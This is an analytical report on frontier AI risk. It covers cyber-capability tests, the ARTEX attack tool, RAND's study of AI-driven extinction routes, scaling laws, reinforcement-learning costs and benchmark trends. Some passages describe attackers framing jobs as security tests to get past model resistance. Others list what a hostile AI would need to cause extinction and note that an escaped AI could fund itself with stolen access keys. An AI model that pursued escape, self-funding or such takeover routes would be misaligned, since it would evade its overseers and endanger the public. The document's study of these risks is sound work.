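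AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test shows only what the models themselves can do. But AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because it thinks the models can probably do more than it saw. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for cyber, "Critical", in September 2026. The AISI result is outside evidence that this was a reasonable precaution.

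### How long an ability stays scarce

A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict the model and cut off customers who misuse it. The company loses both controls once it releases a model for anyone to download, and users can then remove the safety training.

AISI estimates that downloadable models are now four to seven months behind the best ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that lag holds, people will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. This weakens one of the caveats about Zero Energy. Safeguards reduce the danger from OpenAI's own service, but they only delay the wider danger if an equally capable model without them is months away.

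ARTEX shows that attackers don't always need the best model. The FBI found that most were running cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which showed no visible resistance when the attacker described the job as a security test. ARTEX's developer took the original code offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to spread.

A lag on cyber tasks may not carry over to biology. Hacking happens on computers, where a model can try things thousands of times and get each result immediately. A beginner in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment failed, whichever model gave the advice.

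### Attackers and defenders

The same skills help people protect computers. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models. A software company can search its own code before release and fix the flaws it finds, so that no attacker can use them.

Finding a software flaw protects people only once they install the fix. Suppose a company publishes an update on Monday, and an attacker uses AI to compare the old and new versions and finds the flaw by that evening. A bank that updates overnight is safe, but a hospital that has to wait until it can switch off its scanners may be exposed for weeks. AI could therefore make the best-protected organisations safer and everyone else much less safe.

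The NCSC wants organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, disconnect old systems that they can't update, and practise recovering from attacks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, admits in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that none of this advice is new. He also says that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. The FBI has begun a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves against tools like ARTEX (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). Much of the balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends on how quickly ordinary organisations follow advice they already know.

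Vaccines take much longer to reach people than software updates do, so most of the effort in biology has to go into preventing an attack or catching an outbreak early. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* notes new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which should make it harder to buy dangerous sequences. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better outbreak monitoring and earlier warnings. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's job is to speed up work on vaccines and medicines.

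Some of these defences don't have to improve as AI does. If a DNA supplier refuses a suspicious order, the customer doesn't get the DNA, whether they are using a textbook or an excellent chatbot. But someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory may get past several of these defences, which is another reason to take Lentzos's point about existing experts seriously.

### From mass death to extinction

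An attack could kill millions of people without being existential. A 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, examined whether an AI system could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

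Of the obvious threats, the team judged nuclear war the least likely to kill everyone. They imagined an AI system launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, and concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably still leave survivors. People live in too many places to target them all, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Even bombing the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

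Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 1,000 alive in a city of ten million, and more than 800,000 worldwide. The team thinks a few thousand people could be enough to revive the species. They think someone could probably design pathogens that would kill nearly everyone they reached, and that AI could help spread these pathogens quickly. But communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, and an attacker would still have to reach those communities.

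The team thinks ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, because people could move as far as the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an attacker would need to release a few hundred million tonnes of them. That is less than the amount of plastic people make in a year, but making it would still be an enormous industrial project to hide from international monitoring.

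The team expected to find no route to extinction but found two, both extremely difficult though not impossible. Vermeer says none of the routes could happen by accident. He thinks an attempt would fail unless an AI system had extinction as its aim, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help and to keep quiet, and carried on after there were too few people left to support it.

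That list was drawn up for a hostile AI, but it's also useful for thinking about misuse. A human attacker already has the aim, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo can recruit some of the help. The last requirement is much harder for people to meet. A cult that released a plague would have to survive it, then reach the islands, ships and remote villages where others were hiding, while fuel ran out and communications failed. Its members might also give up long before they finished.

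Human extinction through misuse would therefore probably require machines that could keep killing without human help. An AI system that did so after its owners were dead would be outside anyone's control, even if it was still following their orders. No such system exists yet. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen.

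There could be worse threats than the ones RAND examined. Staying away from other people protects against a disease that spreads between people, but it might do much less against an organism that also destroyed crops and animals. This is part of why scientists worry about the mirror bacteria that Nielsen discusses. The difference between known and new weapons matters so much because help with a known pathogen could make a terrible attack more likely, while a new pathogen could also make the worst possible attack more severe.

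An attack could also be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction. Survivors might never rebuild, although Grey and Segerie cite an analysis that gives this an extremely low probability. More plausibly, a government or faction could use the emergency after an attack to take power and never give it up. An attack could do lasting damage this way even if it killed far fewer people than those in RAND's scenarios.

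Computer attacks alone look even less likely than pathogens to cause extinction, since people can rebuild networks and most of humanity lived without them until recently. A long failure of power, water and food supplies could still kill a great many people. Hacking matters more to existential risk as a way to meet RAND's other requirements, because a system that can break into networks has a better chance of controlling machinery and paying for its own survival. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's security researchers watched attackers in one ARTEX campaign steal access keys for AI models and use them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. People were behind that campaign, but an AI system that had escaped its developer could fund itself in the same way.

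## Why each further gain from scaling costs more

Most of the disasters discussed so far would require AI systems more capable than today's. How capable they become depends partly on scaling, which means building bigger models and training them with more data and compute. Scaling has worked very well, but scaling laws show that each further improvement takes far more data and compute than the last.

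### How error falls with compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicted the token that came next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 if the probability was 50%, 2.3 if it was 10%, and zero if it was 100%. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text. A model with an average loss of 3 typically gives the right token about a 1 in 20 chance.

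Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that error falls smoothly as the training data grows. It follows a power law, meaning that the error is proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then measured how the loss of language models depends on size, data and compute. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and they trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their law for compute is:

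L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, and C is the training compute. The formula assumes that developers pick the best model size for their compute budget and have plenty of data. C₀ is a constant, the compute at which the formula gives a loss of 1, and its value depends on details such as how the researchers split text into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, is very small, so the loss falls slowly as compute grows.

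Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. If compute grows by a factor of x, the loss is multiplied by x^−0.05, which equals 1/2 when x is 2^20, or 1,048,576.

Suppose a model has a loss of 4 after one unit of compute. Increasing the compute to ten units lowers the loss to 3.57, so the nine extra units reduce it by 0.43. Each further tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining loss, about 11%. The sixth increase, from 100,000 units to a million, lowers the loss from 2.25 to 2.0, so 900,000 extra units reduce it by only 0.25, less than the first nine extra units did.

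Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and the amount of data (exponent 0.095). Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, as long as nothing else limits the model's performance. The shape of the model hardly mattered. A deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters had losses within a few percent of each other.

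### The Chinchilla formula

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size against the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so doubling either one doubles the compute required. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as big and only 1.8 times as much data.

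Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was wrong and that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier team had used the same training schedule for every model, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models and used the results to design Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the earlier model Gopher, but took about the same compute because it trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, with a lead of more than seven points on MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

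They also fitted a formula to their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "She was born in" could continue with "Paris" or "Lagos". A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, while E stays constant.

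In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the published charts. They got noticeably different values.

| Symbol | What it measures | Original fit (2022) | Re-estimate (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Loss that no model could remove | 1.69 | 1.82 |
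| A | Scale of the penalty for limited size | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | How fast that penalty shrinks as the model grows | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | Scale of the penalty for limited data | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | How fast that penalty shrinks as the data grows | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The paper also reported margins of error so narrow that the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. But correcting these errors didn't change the practical advice. The original formula implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods and the ratio of about 20 they had used to train Chinchilla. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

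### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that people have misread these laws. The straight downward lines on the well-known charts look like steady progress because both axes are logarithmic. On the compute chart, the horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude, while the vertical axis covers about half of one.

Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute needed then grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists usually start to worry about a method when the compute it needs grows faster than about the third power. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers have managed to halve the loss once, but that halving it again would take a million times more compute, and that gains from scaling would probably end after that.

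The same laws convinced people like Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, that scaling was the way forward. The laws held over a more than ten-million-fold range of compute, so a company could predict roughly how much the loss would fall before it paid for a larger model. AI budgets also started very small, so a big company could afford even an experiment thousands of times larger than any before it. The possible reward was a system that could do much of the world's work.

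Ord concludes that progress has been impressive over time but poor for the resources used. OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and roughly 70 times as much again for GPT-4. In most industries, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. But the largest training runs have been using about four times as much compute each year, and at that rate a million-fold increase takes only ten years. (Whether anyone can keep supplying the chips and money is a separate problem.)

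Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of three every year according to an estimate Ord cites. He argues that this lowers the whole compute curve without making it less steep. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), however, claims that better model designs and training methods do produce steeper scaling laws, in which loss falls faster as compute grows. If a new method raised Kaplan's exponent from 0.05 to just 0.06, halving the loss would take about 100,000 times the compute instead of a million.

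How bad the returns look also depends on the measure. The same million-fold increase in compute that halved the loss, from 6 to 3, also raised the probability the model typically gives the right token about twentyfold, from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 20.

The choice of measure matters even more under the Chinchilla formula. With the corrected values, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is a floor that no model can get below. No amount of compute could therefore halve the total, but about 50 times the compute would halve the part above the floor, though this figure is rough because the estimate of the floor is uncertain. Ord is right that returns to compute are diminishing, and the choice of units doesn't change how much compute a given improvement takes. But "a million times the compute to halve the error" overstates the problem if the error includes loss that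 no model could remove.

The loss is also a poor measure of what a model can do. With the corrected values, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, only about 0.03 higher than Chinchilla's, even though Chinchilla did much better on exams. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns that loss does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. Some abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow, and on some tasks larger models have done worse.

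### From fewer mistakes to longer tasks

Many useful jobs take a long series of steps, and one mistake can spoil the whole job. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small improvements in accuracy on each step can therefore let a model finish much longer jobs.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p^t. To find how many steps it can do with a 50% chance of success, set p^t equal to 0.5 and solve for t:

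t = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that is 90% accurate on each step has about a 50% chance of finishing a task of six or seven steps without an error. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, at 99.9% about 693, and at 99.99% about 6,930. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% looks even smaller, but each makes the longest task the model can do at that success rate about ten times as long.

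In this formula, halving the error rate doubles the length of the job. But the formula doesn't show how much compute it takes to halve the error rate, so the argument supports scaling less than it first appears to. If the error rate fell as slowly as the loss does in Kaplan's law, developers would need a million times the compute to double the length of the job. To double it with far less compute, the error rate on each step has to fall much faster than the loss. The time horizons that METR measures had been doubling about every seven months when Sinha's team wrote, so the error rate evidently did fall fast. But developers were also improving their training methods over the same period, so scale doesn't explain all of the improvement.

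The formula also assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself. LeCun made similar assumptions in 2023 but drew a pessimistic conclusion from them, since the chance of getting everything right shrinks with every step. Self-correction can greatly increase the number of steps a model can handle. For example, if a programming agent is 99% accurate at each step but runs tests that catch nine out of ten of its mistakes in time to fix them, it performs as if it were 99.9% accurate, and its limit rises from 69 steps to 693.

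In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord summarizes his work and describes a very similar model of real AI tasks. An agent's success rate falls on longer tasks roughly as if it had a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a simple task that didn't depend on planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary in which each common five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, its chance would have fallen to 50% only after about 69 turns.

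Part of the reason is that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the conversation, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models lasted for more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, though the researchers had at most four sizes from any family. Larger models still made more mistakes after seeing earlier ones, but models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer didn't have this problem.

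Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Even very large models couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers without it, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176 at 80% accuracy or better, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. These models are from 2025, and adding up numbers is very different from running a company or a cyberattack, where an agent has to decide the steps. The researchers say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

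*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* points out that small gains can also matter because some tasks may have thresholds. If a $100 answer always falls just short of solving an open research problem and a $100,000 answer solves it, the expensive answer could be worth far more than a thousand cheap ones. The post doesn't establish how common such tasks are.

### The price of reinforcement learning

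The laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann describe pre-training. Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, because the result is usually a pass rate and no pass rate can go above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying it. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) They fitted an S-shaped curve:

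R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach if training went on forever. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. (A and B have nothing to do with the A and B in the Chinchilla formula.)

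In a made-up example, a model starts at a 20% pass rate and has a ceiling of 60% regardless of compute, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. Its pass rate is 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000, and 56% after 90,000. Tripling the compute again adds less than three points.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on maths problems, and the second half closely followed the forecast. They found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while many other popular tricks only helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. Some recipes that did better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who judged them by short runs would have picked the wrong one.

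The 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* notes that a much larger model in the study matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, then surpassed it. So when one of these curves levels off, it shows the limit of a particular model, training recipe and set of problems, not of AI in general.

It's often hard to tell whether a curve has a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before that, a formula with a ceiling and one without, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, both fit almost perfectly. On maths, both formulas predicted results well up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable on coding and planning. Such curves can't reliably predict what happens with a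 thousand times the compute.

### The price of longer answers

Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use long reasoning, so developers can get better answers by using more compute for each one. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord uses charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models to compare the gains from adding compute to each answer with the gains from adding it to reinforcement learning. On a hard maths exam for high school students, 100 times as much compute per answer raised a model's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

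Ord then makes a rougher estimate. Earlier research suggests that a 100-fold increase in training compute, like each step from GPT-1 through GPT-4, improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in compute per answer. If so, getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take about a million-fold increase in the compute used for it.

Scaling reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies started with so little of it. A tenfold increase, from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a point xAI suggested it had reached with Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total bill by 5.5. Ord expected room for perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before scaling it further became too expensive. After that, developers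 would have to rely on longer answers, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord concludes a lot from very little data. He read the slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes mostly had no numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make its first attempts efficient while reinforcement learning was such a small part of the cost. In the study by Khatri's team, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one, although at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's training. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 10,000, but doubling the slope would only make reinforcement learning scale as well as longer answers do, and its returns would still diminish.

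Epoch AI also argues that the cost of any given ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, as chips improve and smaller models learn from larger ones. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models that learned from larger ones tend to do better on tests than on other work.

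This supports Toner's point that dangerous abilities soon get cheaper. If hacking follows the same trend, the $168 run against AISI's Zero Energy network would cost about $17 to $34 a year later.

Cheaper answers don't remove diminishing returns for the most capable models, though. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if compute used for answering can substitute for compute used for training, adding more of it should bring the same kind of diminishing returns. The best abilities available at any given time could stay very expensive even as the previous year's become cheap.

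### Whether size still matters

The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), arguing that size has become a poor guide to performance. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* notes that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker finds the same trend in two years of entries to a public leaderboard. She credits techniques that add little to training costs, such as training small models on the outputs of larger ones and getting models to reason step by step.

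An older forecast by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested diminishing returns in how often AI-written programs work. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had improved the pass rate from about 65% to 75%, and the trend implied that even a trillion-dollar model would reach only 90%. But people had already beaten that by using existing models more cleverly.

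Hooker's examples show that methods have improved enormously, but they compare newer small models with older large ones, so they don't show that scale has stopped helping. A company can apply most of the new methods to a large model too, and would expect an even better result. A model's parameter count also doesn't determine how much compute its training used. Chinchilla used about the same compute as a model four times its size and beat it by training on more text, and the Chinchilla formula, itself a scaling law, explains why.

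Hooker's argument is stronger as a warning about regulation. Some governments use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether passing a given amount of compute changes how risky a model is. If a small model next year can do what only a very large one can do today, a threshold set for today's largest models will miss it. Diminishing returns might then delay the first system that could escape human control, but do little to keep existing dangerous abilities from people who want to misuse them.

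## Whether capability gains have slowed since 2023

Higher costs don't by themselves show that progress has slowed. The record since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 shows whether capability has kept growing. In late 2024, many well-informed people thought it had nearly stopped growing.

### The reports of a wall

In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, was a disappointment. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati wrote in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* that ChatGPT was gaining users while its underlying models were improving more slowly. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, unnamed employees said that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model was only a little better, a far smaller improvement than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's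 new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that Orion was better with language but not consistently better at programming.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the people most associated with scaling, told Reuters that month that gains from bigger pre-training runs had levelled off. He called the 2010s the age of scaling and said researchers were back in an age of discovery.

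OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That July, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* called it a "modest" improvement that still made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for GPT-4o. The commentary said the industry had apparently recognised that scaling up training had "hit a wall", and that language models were no longer improving exponentially, as they had in 2022 and 2023. It also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

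GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and also lowered some people's expectations. One commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, took GPT-5's test results as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI progress keeps accelerating.

These claims differ, though people often treated them all as evidence for one conclusion. The Orion reports were about only one way of improving a model, making the pre-training run bigger. The AAAI survey asked whether current methods would lead to general intelligence, and respondents who doubted it could still have expected many more years of rapid progress. Only the Brookings commentary claimed that capability itself had nearly stopped growing.

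### How reasoning models changed the picture

OpenAI already had another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it had released early versions of o1, a "reasoning model" trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was "prioritizing shipping o1 and its successors" and didn't have enough compute to launch many things at once. The Information attributed this choice to the slower improvement of the GPT series.

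The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, gives a rough idea of how much reasoning added to capabilities. OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, so the two models share most of their pre-training. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 and o1 scores 143. GPT-4.5, which had a much bigger pre-training run, scores 138. A month after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. R1 scores almost seven points higher than V3, which had come out less than four weeks earlier.

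GPT-4.5 was the best non-reasoning model on Epoch's list, but it came out ten weeks after a reasoning model that scored five points higher. Its cool reception is what one would expect if pre-training had begun to yield smaller gains and another way of improving models had overtaken it.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025, every major general-purpose model was trained partly with reinforcement learning. They also reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year, and that this and similar gains had come largely without bigger training runs. They concluded that AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau.

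That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. If Ord is right that the first gains from reinforcement learning took unusually little compute, they are a poor guide to later ones. The Brookings criticism that has held up best is that the improvements were mostly in science, maths, logic and coding, where a program can check the answer.

### What the capabilities index shows

Epoch AI builds the ECI from the results of dozens of benchmarks. Any single benchmark would be too hard for a 2023 model or too easy for a 2026 one. But many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so Epoch can estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others and put all the models on one scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

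| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
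| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The leading models hardly improved in the year after GPT-4, when the best score rose by 0.3 points. The best score then rose by 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1. The Orion reports of a slowdown came out near the end of those seven months, after the lull had ended.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Recent gains look no slower. The best score rose by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year. The models OpenAI and Anthropic released in July 2026 didn't beat Fable 5, but in September Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since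 August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

These numbers are too imprecise to show a change of pace over a few months. For example, the intervals for GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap, so the true gain between them could be much smaller or larger than four points. The difference between 14 and 6 also partly reflects two kinds of model rather than two periods, and the slower line includes the lull after GPT-4.

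A deeper problem is that nobody knows how much improvement a point on the index represents. The step from 150 to 155 may not be as big an advance as the step from 130 to 135. Stretching the top of the scale would make a steady rise look like an acceleration, and compressing it would make the same rise look like a slowdown. The index is better evidence that new models have kept outperforming their predecessors across many tests than it is of how fast they have improved. Rescaling can't change the order of the models, and new models would not have kept moving ahead if progress had stopped in 2024.

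It's hard to tell whether progress sped up again in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks it did, but accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace with one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview. His case depends on Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR has studied.

### Time horizons and the ceiling of the tests

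METR's time horizons avoid the problem of arbitrary points by measuring tasks by how long they take people. METR estimates how long each task in a large set takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

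*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It argued that even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, in under a decade agents would be doing software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at seven months each, the error would delay that point by less than two years.

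Progress then became faster. The best model at the end of 2024, o1, had a horizon of 41 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 53 minutes by December. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) pointed out that this was a fourfold rise during a year when people were discussing a slowdown. It suggested that most users hadn't noticed because older models could already answer their everyday questions, and the big gains were in coding agents they never used.

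In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates are closer to four months. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too cautious. The longest horizon had been about five hours when she made the forecast, and Claude Opus 4.6 had since reached about twelve.

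By then the measure was becoming unreliable. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66. The test set contained few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it could conclude only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it regards any figure above that as unreliable. Without more long tasks, the test can't be used to tell whether progress beyond that point has stopped or accelerated.

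METR published a new version, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

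This supports the complaint that the gains have come mostly where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and it's hard to score a new research direction that may take a year to produce results. But these results only measure how good models' judgement is now. To show that it has stopped improving, METR would have to repeat the tests on later models.

### Benchmarks that fill up or turn out to be faulty

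Researchers designed several tests to stay hard for years, but models have caught up much sooner. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected edition that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These changes could explain some of the rise, but not much. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would mean only about 9% on the rest.

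ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games with no instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.5% when it was released in March 2026 and 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% with its standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to help the model manage what it has seen so far.

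More than a third of the higher score thus depended on the software around the model. The fair score to compare with March's is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in six months. But the higher score also matters for judging danger, because anyone who uses a model for real work will choose the software that makes it perform best.

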